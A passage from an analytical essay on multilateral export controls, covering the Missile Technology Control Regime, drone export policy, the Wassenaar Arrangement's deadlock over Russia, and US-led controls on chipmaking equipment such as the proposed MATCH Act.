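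India's later missiles support the scientists' view. In 2012 India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before the country's own cryogenic engine first worked in flight. Refusing the technology delayed India's satellite launcher but did not stop India from building long-range missiles.

Koptev gave the critics their best quotation. The India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports that he told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in satellite launching. He also expected Russia to earn about $600 million by staying on good terms with Washington, compared with $350 million from India, which was by then the usual estimate of the contract's value. Moscow News blamed an American aerospace lobby. But Koptev was defending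 an unpopular concession before a hostile parliament, so he had reason to make it sound profitable. His testimony is also better evidence of Russia's motives than of America's.

The United States replied that the rules covered the deal whatever the engine was for. The rules dated from 1987, well before the contract, and listed complete rocket stages and engines, and the know-how to make them. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, said there was "no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes", so governments had to judge the technology itself. Some of what Indian engineers would have learned, such as how to build high-speed fuel pumps and assemble a stage, could also have helped them with other rockets.

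The revised deal is consistent with both explanations. A government worried about missiles would object more to the transfer of know-how than to the sale of a few finished engines, for the reasons the Bucy Report gave in 1976. But a launch company would also rather have India buy engines than make them. The offer to Russia is harder to explain as protection for American industry. Russia already had powerful, cheap rockets, and letting it compete to launch Western satellites, even under a limit, probably cost American and European launch companies more than India could have taken from them in the 1990s.

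This episode nevertheless looks more like protection of incumbents than any other in the regime's history. The military danger was small, and the established launching countries kept a newcomer out of part of their market for years. An opinion article in The Week (2026) argues that neither the regime nor American law could have stopped the contract if the Soviet Union had still been as strong as at the height of the Cold War. That seems likely, because the United States needed both the threat and the offer to persuade even a supplier that was short of money.

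### The Condor and other missile programmes

American officials had recently encountered a missile presented as a space rocket. Argentina said its Condor II, with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, was for launching satellites. In July 1988 American intelligence found that the project's ultimate aim was to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

The Condor also showed how weak the new rules were. In the winter of 1987–88, less than a year after the regime began, it emerged that many West European companies, some from member countries, were supplying the project. Help also came from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. No agency checked whether members applied the guidelines in the same way. In September 1988 the members met in Rome and agreed on the need to restrain the Condor.

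President Carlos Menem closed the programme in 1991, when he wanted closer relations with Washington, and Argentina joined the regime two years later. The world was surely safer for it, since Iraq had fired modified Scuds at American forces and their allies that year. The export rules made the Condor slower and more expensive to develop by denying it parts, but Argentina's change of government and American pressure probably did more to end it.

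Bowen concluded in 1997 that the regime had slowed the spread of missiles "dramatically" by making them more expensive and politically harder to acquire. An independent panel led by Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, called the regime a positive influence but thought American intelligence relied on it too heavily. North Korea and Iran both launched missiles in 1998, which Pikayev (2001) took as dramatic proof that the controls were inadequate.

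The suppliers most willing to sell were also outside the regime at first. In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres. The founders had left the Soviet Union out of the negotiations, and Bowen thinks this was probably because it earned too much money and influence from missile exports to be interested. Admitting a supplier did not always stop it from spreading missile technology. Russia joined in 1995, but the US government's Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States described extensive evidence that Russian missile technology had been reaching Iraq and Iran since then.

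On this evidence, the regime made it harder for countries that depended on Western parts to build missiles, but had much less effect on those that could buy from North Korea, China or Russia.

### Joining after success

By 1997 the members included Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all of which the regime had once targeted. According to Pikayev, US policy was that no new member except Russia and China could keep missiles with a range of more than 300 kilometres. Argentina and South Africa gave up their long-range rockets before they joined, but Brazil kept its satellite launcher. In 1997 Ukraine's talks with the United States were deadlocked because Ukraine refused to give up its Scuds.

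India, by contrast, kept all its missiles when it joined in 2016 with American support, eight years after winning its exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, suggests that India may have wanted membership partly to make those missiles look more legitimate. Membership also let India and Russia, already a member, extend the range of their jointly produced BrahMos cruise missile, which they had kept just under 300 kilometres.

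The other members had good security reasons to admit India, because it could now export missiles and they wanted it to follow their rules. But Argentina had to abandon its rocket to join, while India developed long-range missiles despite the controls and was allowed to keep them. A government deciding whether to comply could reasonably conclude that it would do better to develop missiles first and join later. India's relations with Washington had also changed greatly since 1992, which probably mattered more than its technical progress.

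China has been technically capable for much longer, but its application is still stalled. Brockmann and Héau record that Brazil took over as chair in 2023 and promised to balance the control of missile technology against the right to obtain it for legitimate purposes. That year the members failed, for the second time in a row, to agree on a public statement.

### Drones

The guidelines put drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres in the same category as ballistic missiles. These included the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that can carry bombs and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States has exported drones of this class to France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all members of the regime.

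China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but never joined the regime, and it sold armed drones much more freely than the United States did. By SIPRI's count, China delivered about 280 to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Buyers such as the United Arab Emirates, which struggled to get the best American drones, could turn to China.

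Here the members, especially the United States, gave up sales and gained little security in return, since buyers got drones anyway from a less strict supplier. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* had made the same argument about missile technology. If the regime restrains only its members, stricter enforcement mostly increases the profits of suppliers outside it.

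From 2017 the United States proposed treating most drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, while keeping the strict rules for cruise missiles and the most advanced combat drones. American officials argued their case at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the members, but some members would not agree. In July 2020 the first Trump administration adopted the speed threshold for its own exports. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, defended the decision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020). He argued that a government can overcome a presumption of denial for good reason, much as a court can overcome the presumption of innocence. He also thought that rules from the 1980s were letting the least responsible sellers take a growing market.

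Ford was right that the text allows exceptions on "rare occasions", but a standing policy for a whole class of drones is a generous reading of that phrase. Commercial pressure also played a part. Kimball (2020) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the decision followed years of lobbying by major American weapons manufacturers.

The Biden administration kept the policy. In January 2025 it went further and told officials to be more flexible about exporting some missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It still ruled out the sale of complete factories.

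The second Trump administration announced in September 2025 that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime had never covered. An official said the change would make the country "the premier drone provider" and stop it from losing the market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Turkey is also a member of the regime, but the presumption of denial does not apply to its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, because it carries only about 150 kilograms. The change was expected to let Saudi Arabia buy more than 100 MQ-9s, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2025). By July 2026 the manufacturer had signed deals worth $12 billion for a newer version, the MQ-9B, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*, though some of the deals predated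 the new policy.

In 1992 American officials insisted that India's intended use for its engines was irrelevant. In 2020 they argued that slow drones should face looser controls because hardly anyone would use them to deliver nuclear weapons. Both positions can be defended, since the later one also relied on a technical limit and still barred the sale of production technology. But India's engines were at least as poorly suited to nuclear delivery as a Reaper, and the United States made an exception only when its own manufacturers were losing business.

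The danger from relaxing the rules is uncertain. Some experts fear that a hostile government could turn a large drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that reports by the RAND research institute in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of drones spreading such agents. It also says it is unclear whether any country is trying to turn drones into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime for many years, was more worried about the precedent. If members relax the rules for drones because armies find them useful in ordinary wars, they may find it hard to refuse to do the same for missiles with conventional warheads.

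Smaller drones have since become more important in war than the large ones the regime restricts. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of military drone exports in recent years, according to SIPRI data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology, so most of the drones it delivered were presumably smaller. The Shahed drones that Iran supplied to Russia fly well over 1,000 kilometres but carry only about 50 kilograms of explosive, a tenth of the payload specified in the regime's main test.

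The United States and China, the leading rivals in this market, are both revising their export rules. In August 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls on a range of drones and parts, partly because buyers could already get similar items elsewhere, according to the law firm Steptoe. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reported that in October China announced tighter controls on some higher-risk drone items and simpler procedures for others that had become common in civilian use. The changes were set to take effect on 18 November.

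## The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a supplier group with 42 members that covers conventional weapons and a broad range of dual-use goods, including computers, lasers and chipmaking machines. It is named after the Dutch town where its founders met. It succeeded COCOM, which disbanded in March 1994. The founders kept using COCOM's control lists until they agreed on new ones, but they gave up COCOM's power to stop a member's sale. China does not belong to the group, but its justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, came from the group's list.

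### What the members promise

By the mid-1990s Western governments no longer had a common enemy. Russia and four other formerly communist countries joined the negotiations in September 1995, and 33 countries approved the founding rules in July 1996. The rules, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), are meant to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use goods, and include a commitment that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". In 1998 the members adopted non-binding guidance on recognising a destabilising build-up. It consists mostly of questions, such as what a country's military doctrine is and how it gets on with its neighbours.

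Each government decides for itself which sales to license. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a buyer outside the group. It tells the other members within 60 days, but Italy may still sell the buyer the same laser. If Italy licenses the sale within three years of Germany's refusal, it has to notify the others, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The laser may already have arrived by then. Under a no-undercut rule, Italy would have had to consult Germany first. The duty to notify covers only the more sensitive goods on the list. For the rest, members report their refusals in bulk twice a year.

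The group decides by consensus, so any member can veto a new entry on the control list or the admission of a new member. Unlike COCOM members, however, Wassenaar members cannot veto a sale.

Some members did not fully accept the dual-use list. Russia and Ukraine still described it as only a reference in 2015, as France had until 2009. The group also has no inspectors and no equivalent of the nuclear group's common conditions of supply. It publishes examples of the assurances that governments commonly ask of buyers, but a buyer who gives them is not entitled to the goods and still needs approval from the licensing office that handles the sale.

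### Disagreement over China

The members' biggest disagreement has been over China. In the 1990s, China launched a chipmaking programme called Project 909. According to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license their own companies.

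William Reinsch, then in charge of American export licensing, told a Senate hearing in April 2000 that the group's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat" (quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026). They had told him that they would serve that market, and some of them wanted China to join the group.

Most of what Wassenaar has achieved is agreement on which goods are sensitive, which governments can reach even when they disagree about which buyers are dangerous. Its list determines when an exporter must ask for a licence, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one. A group like this can't keep goods from a buyer if one member that can supply them is willing to sell. It would also make a poor cartel, since members can take the orders that others refuse.

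A country that wants to join must make or export arms or industrial equipment, have effective export controls and follow the other groups' rules. India, the newest member, joined in 2017. China makes such goods, but it is unclear whether it has ever applied. SIPRI lists Wassenaar among the groups China applied to in the 2000s, while a diplomatic source in Vienna told a newspaper that it never had. The source may be right, because a 2015 report by the charity Saferworld discussed a Chinese application as a future possibility. To join, China would need the consent of every member, including the United States and Japan.

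The controls affect China even though it is outside the Arrangement, and in 2022 its foreign ministry complained that "certain countries" were trying to turn the existing groups into "a new COCOM". China's absence also complicates members' decisions about what to list, because they consider whether buyers can get an item from countries outside the group. As Chinese industry improves, more items will be available from China.

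### How quantum computers reached the control lists

The process for adding an item to the Wassenaar list can get stuck, as the history of quantum computers shows. These experimental machines could eventually break some widely used encryption. A member proposes an entry, technical experts from the member states work on the wording, and the full membership decides at its annual meeting in December. This can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, which Reinsch co-wrote.

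Each government must then change its own rules. The United States put the December 2021 decisions into force in two stages, starting in August 2022. In October 2023 it published the rule carrying out the December 2022 decisions, BIS's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). So a control can reach exporters most of a year after the members agree on it, even when nobody objects.

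Wassenaar members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years when Russia blocked American proposals on quantum technology, according to reports cited by Brockmann and Héau. Supporters of the proposals then began to impose their own controls on quantum computers. France did so in February 2024, Britain in March, Canada in June, and the United States and Japan in September.

This left a gap inside the European Union, where goods move freely between member states. A company could ship a quantum computer from France to a member state that did not control such machines and export it from there. The European Commission could not close the gap itself because, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), it had no authority to add most items to the common list independently of groups such as Wassenaar.

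In May 2025 the EU's member states unanimously endorsed new commitments under Wassenaar, as ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* records, although Wassenaar had not been able to adopt them. This let the Commission treat them as commitments the member states had accepted, and in September it added the items to the EU list. The blocked items have their own series of numbers, with quantum computers at 4A506, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, 21 months after France had acted.

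### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia has not vetoed every proposal. In December 2022, nine months after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the controls on high-performance computers. In 2023 they added equipment for making certain electronic components.

But some of the most important proposals failed. In March 2023, when the Netherlands announced its own controls on chipmaking equipment, the Dutch trade minister said Wassenaar was unlikely to agree on them because Russia might object. By staying in the group, Russia also keeps some international standing and can prevent the group from turning against it. Governments that wanted to cut off exports to Russia had to coordinate elsewhere, because Russia was a member and the group had promised not to target anyone.

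American interest in the Arrangement has also fallen. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI. Removing Russia to end its veto would not solve this problem.

The members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 with Japan as chair. They revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions neither quantum computers nor chipmaking equipment. These updates are useful, but the members are settling the most contentious questions outside the group.

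South Korea took over the chair in January 2026, the group's thirtieth year. In August the head of the group's secretariat, György Molnár, told members of the Arms Trade Treaty that the control lists were "a public good" and that the group held regular talks with 45 countries outside it. The next month the European Commission updated its own list again. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined the 2025 decisions with further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions included some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used to print circuits. The full membership was due to meet again in December 2026.

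### Wassenaar minus one

In January 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other 41 members would expel Russia or carry on without it. CSIS sees difficulties with every version of this idea. The rules contain no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to expel Russia would need Russia's consent. Trying to force it out might also drive away other members. The other members could all leave and found a new group, but many countries would then have to rewrite laws that refer to the Wassenaar list.

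Some members have instead adopted matching national controls. The American rule of 6 September 2024 covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest type of transistor, and industrial 3D printing. It required a licence for exports to every country, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls on the same item. Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced enough controls to qualify for the exception on at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

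This works around Russia's veto because each government acts under its own law, without a group vote. It also gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt the controls, because their companies can then buy from American suppliers with less delay. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* calls this approach a new control regime. That seems a little generous, because the partners have aligned their lists but may still disagree about which buyers to refuse.

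The American rule does show whom Washington wants to refuse. For items that still need a licence, officials apply a presumption of approval to close partners and a presumption of denial to destinations such as China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. They consider other countries case by case. Wassenaar's members had never agreed on such a ranking of buyers. The United States also decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, and it is hard to imagine China gaining the exception by adopting equivalent controls.

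### Proposals for a club of technology holders

Some people want to go further and create a fifth supplier group. Brockmann and Héau found that the calls came mainly from American officials and commentators, who tended to emphasise geopolitical competition and national security over Wassenaar's aim of international stability. An early proposal, CSIS's paper of January 2023, recommended a coalition that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have important chip industries and have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's but are not members. The coalition's members would agree on a list of advanced technologies, give advance notice of exports and help enforce the rules. CSIS's later paper mentions a smaller group modelled on the G7, with South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands added.

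The practical case for a smaller group is strong. A few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and they could decide faster than Wassenaar's 42 governments, which include Russia. The 2023 paper also argued that if only the United States restricted its exports, foreign companies would replace American parts and take American customers. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, had just cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million because of new American rules.

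The paper's stated purpose was to limit China's military power, but it also spoke of "halting Chinese progress in achieving advanced semiconductor capabilities". The concern was that China combines civilian and military technology, so a better chip industry would mean better weapons. Even if that is right, halting the industry would hold back every Chinese company that competes with the members' companies. China also could not qualify for such a group by becoming a capable producer, because the group would aim partly to prevent that.

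According to CSIS, European governments fear that openly singling out China would provoke Beijing and endanger their trade, and including more countries might keep the controls from favouring American companies too much. A broad membership offers some protection against such favouritism. Argentina, Mexico and South Africa have little advanced chip industry to protect, so their agreement to a control on chips is modest evidence that it serves a wider purpose than commercial advantage. In a group limited to countries that hold the technology, every government would have companies that might gain.

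SIPRI objects that controls aimed at particular states weaken the legitimacy of export controls in general. Many countries now copy the Wassenaar list voluntarily, and they may be less willing to copy the list of a club formed against China. This would matter because a small group of producers depends on other countries to stop its goods from being resold. Russia still obtains foreign components despite export controls. After one night of Russian strikes in October 2025, Ukraine's president said that the 549 weapons used had contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, including parts from American, European and Japanese companies. WorldECR reports that such components reach Russia through intermediaries in places such as Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, which is itself a Wassenaar member.

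The controls adopted since 2024 have kept some of Wassenaar's legitimacy, since experts from all the members had discussed many of the items before Russia blocked them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing groups. SIPRI researchers have suggested that members might try to bring China further in by reviewing the applications it is believed to have made, though they say this would be very difficult at present. Bringing China in would put more of the world's suppliers under one set of rules, but it would also give China a veto over new chip controls, which are mostly meant to restrict it.

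## Chipmaking equipment: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Pax Silica

The strictest controls governments have arranged outside Wassenaar cover chipmaking machines. A country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them, but it needs equipment from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of this equipment to China and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to do the same. By late 2026 Congress was considering a law that would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments did not impose similar restrictions.

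### What lithography machines do

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers built up on a disc of silicon. To make a layer, a factory coats the disc with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask, projecting a smaller image of the pattern onto the film. Other machines follow this pattern to etch material away or deposit it, and inspection machines check for faults.

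The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip. The width of the narrowest lines a machine can print in one exposure is about

*k* × wavelength / *NA*.

Here *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the factory's process and cannot go below about 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They reach an *NA* of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the silicon, a technique called immersion. If *k* is 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an *NA* of 0.33, so at the same *k* they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

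A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by using immersion machines to expose the same layer several times, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese chipmakers have done this, which is why governments argue so much about immersion machines.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It also makes most of the world's immersion lithography machines, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. The leading companies in etching, deposition and inspection are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A chip factory needs all these kinds of machine, so a restriction shared by the three governments is very hard to avoid.

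The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, so the Dutch government could keep them from a buyer without the help of a supplier group. American officials also have some power over ASML, because its Californian subsidiary, Cymer, supplies its DUV light sources.

### From the October 2022 rules to the 2023 understanding

EUV machines were the first to be restricted. ASML has never shipped one to China, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to since 2019. In June 2026 the United States accused ASML of letting one reach China, which ASML denied. Nobody had published any evidence for the accusation when *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported the dispute.

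In October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further, requiring licences for equipment bound for Chinese factories that made processors or memory chips beyond set technical levels. Officials applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and judged foreign-owned ones case by case. The rules also stopped Americans from helping such factories without a licence, so the American toolmakers had to withdraw their service engineers.

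These rules left Dutch and Japanese companies free to take many of the orders that American companies had to refuse. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding in Washington, but they published no text, so its terms have to be inferred from what each government did next. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines in September. Neither government named China as the target.

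In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over some older ASML immersion machines headed for advanced Chinese factories, because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models, and in 2025 it added measuring and inspection equipment to its controls. New American rules in December 2024 claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with suitable controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan. The allies kept formal control of their licensing, but under the threat that Washington would take it over if they didn't restrict sales themselves.

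### The gap over servicing

Chipmaking machines need so much maintenance that toolmakers keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on China and technology. American companies are not allowed to do this work at advanced Chinese factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even on machines they can no longer sell there.

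A ban on servicing could therefore affect machines that China already has, which a ban on sales can't. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all stop working within a year. The newsletter doubts this, because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and could carry on under a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine uses up its lasers, for instance, and nobody knows how well Chinese substitutes would work. China's own etching and deposition machines are good enough to replace many foreign ones eventually, but its lithography machines are not, so a servicing ban would probably do the most harm to lithography.

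### What the MATCH Act would require

On 2 April 2026 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the MATCH Act gave allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to control their companies' equipment itself.

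The House version soon became slightly milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee text from April, gives allies a deadline of 240 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner filed in June to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, keeps that deadline. Press reports in November still gave 150 days, so it is unclear which period a final law would contain.

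Under the June text, American officials would have 90 days to list "chokepoint" machines and parts, meaning those that no "country of concern", including China, makes in high volume and to a comparable standard. They would also list the Chinese factories to restrict. Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask each allied supplier to refuse chokepoint equipment to almost all of China and a much wider range of goods to the listed factories.

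At the deadline, officials would either certify that every ally had complied or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, for allies that were taking concrete steps. For other allies that had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with more than "zero percent" controlled American content, or cut off essential American parts. Similar extraterritorial controls divided COCOM's members over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but the threat is stronger now because ASML could not easily do without American light sources.

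Officials could lift the American controls for an ally that later adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them if the ally relaxed its own. ChinaTalk describes the bill as making American controls almost impossible to change, which seems overstated, since the law would expire after five years.

The bill's sponsors have a good practical reason for restricting equipment across all of China. When a rule covers only certain factories, a front company can buy the machine and pass it on. Senator Pete Ricketts makes this argument in a press release from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). But a national ban also affects factories that make older chips for cars and household appliances. The press release includes complaints that China subsidises its chip industry and that Chinese-made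 older chips are now common in American weapons and infrastructure.

The bill also exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and continue to run. A South Korean company's existing plant there could buy an immersion machine that a Chinese competitor could not. This is a reasonable security distinction, because a foreign owner is less likely to make chips for the Chinese army, but it depends on who owns the factory and not on how dangerous the machine is. The bill gives Chinese chipmakers no way to qualify for the equipment, such as by accepting inspectors.

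The clause that would do most to hold back a competitor treats every factory of a Chinese chipmaking equipment company as a restricted facility, however basic its products. Allied companies could not sell these factories components with American content. A government worried about Chinese weapons would want this clause because the other controls would lose much of their force if China made its own advanced equipment. An established toolmaker that wanted to keep out new competitors would want it too.

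The House's June text is about as strict on servicing as the original bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original bill applied a presumption of denial to servicing, spare parts and technical support at the factories of named Chinese companies. The June text requires a licence for servicing at the listed factories, and officials would have to certify to Congress every year that licence applications face the same presumption of denial as equipment sales.

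### The defence bill and the Dutch campaign against it

Sponsors like to attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress passes one every year. In mid-July, Senate leaders were preparing to add the MATCH Act and two bills on finished AI chips to the Senate's version, according to a press report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Chinese government denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

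The Dutch government had been lobbying against the MATCH Act for months, and in November it became more outspoken. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it passed, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). His priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill, because its inclusion had made it much more likely to pass soon. The next day ten members of parliament submitted a motion urging the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly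 opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

Other European governments took the Dutch side. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris. France's trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available but that Paris would not react impulsively. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) is the source for these statements. It appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and relies heavily on Reuters and Bloomberg. China has an interest in publicising quarrels among Western allies, but the Dutch objections also appear in European reports.

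The Dutch foreign minister had visited Beijing on 25 November and told reporters that his government was trying to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart reaffirmed that their countries would keep consulting each other about export controls. The Netherlands restricts some sales to China but still treats it as a customer whose objections should be heard, whereas COCOM's members did not consult Moscow about what to withhold from it.

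On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Gallego still expected enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology. The bill was not yet law, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

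### Who loses the sales

American critics complain that uneven rules have cost American companies sales without keeping the equipment from China. Ricketts said that the current arrangement "puts American companies last". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accused foreign suppliers of free riding and of filling orders that American companies had to refuse. No-undercut rules exist to prevent such sales. If Tokyo Electron sells a Chinese factory an etching machine that Lam Research is barred from selling, the factory still gets its machine and Lam loses the revenue.

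The complaint is weaker when applied to ASML, which has no American competitor in lithography. If the Dutch government stops an immersion machine from going to China, no American company gets the order. American toolmakers might even lose sales, since a factory that cannot print patterns has less use for etching machines. American companies have not given up the Chinese market either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the bill, says in Baumgartner's press release that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest.

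Even so, the House text protects American companies in particular. The Commerce Department may not grant an ally extra time in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied companies. Another clause specifies that the law does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. These provisions are meant to share the losses among suppliers, though officials could also use the first to justify favouring American toolmakers.

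The allies reply that they would bear most of the new losses. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That figure is probably an upper limit, because the House text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China and may not cover some of ASML's older machines. ASML's servicing business, which brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, is also at risk, though only part of that revenue came from China.

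American toolmakers have stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories, so Dutch and Japanese companies would be giving up work that the Americans have already lost. Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm lost money on supply but made it back in its main business, whereas here ASML would lose sales and American developers would get much of any lead in AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank quoted by Manufacturing Dive, supports the bill because it would "better preserve U.S. AI leadership over the long term".

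The Netherlands would share in the security benefit if the controls weakened China's armed forces. It accepts that some controls are justified but argues that its existing ones are enough. Šefčovič went further and said there was "no leakage", but the bill's supporters complain mainly about sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese law allows. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that further limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. He may be right, though ASML has a financial reason to make this argument.

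Some supporters of the MATCH Act openly want it to bring commercial gains as well as keep advanced chips from the Chinese army. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it would ensure that the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing, and the resulting jobs, went to the United States and its allies instead of China. Not every supporter necessarily shares this aim, but if the law worked as Moolenaar hoped, it would reduce competition from China even in chips with no military use.

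### Pax Silica

In December 2025, four months before the MATCH Act, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, on widening access to AI, had 35.

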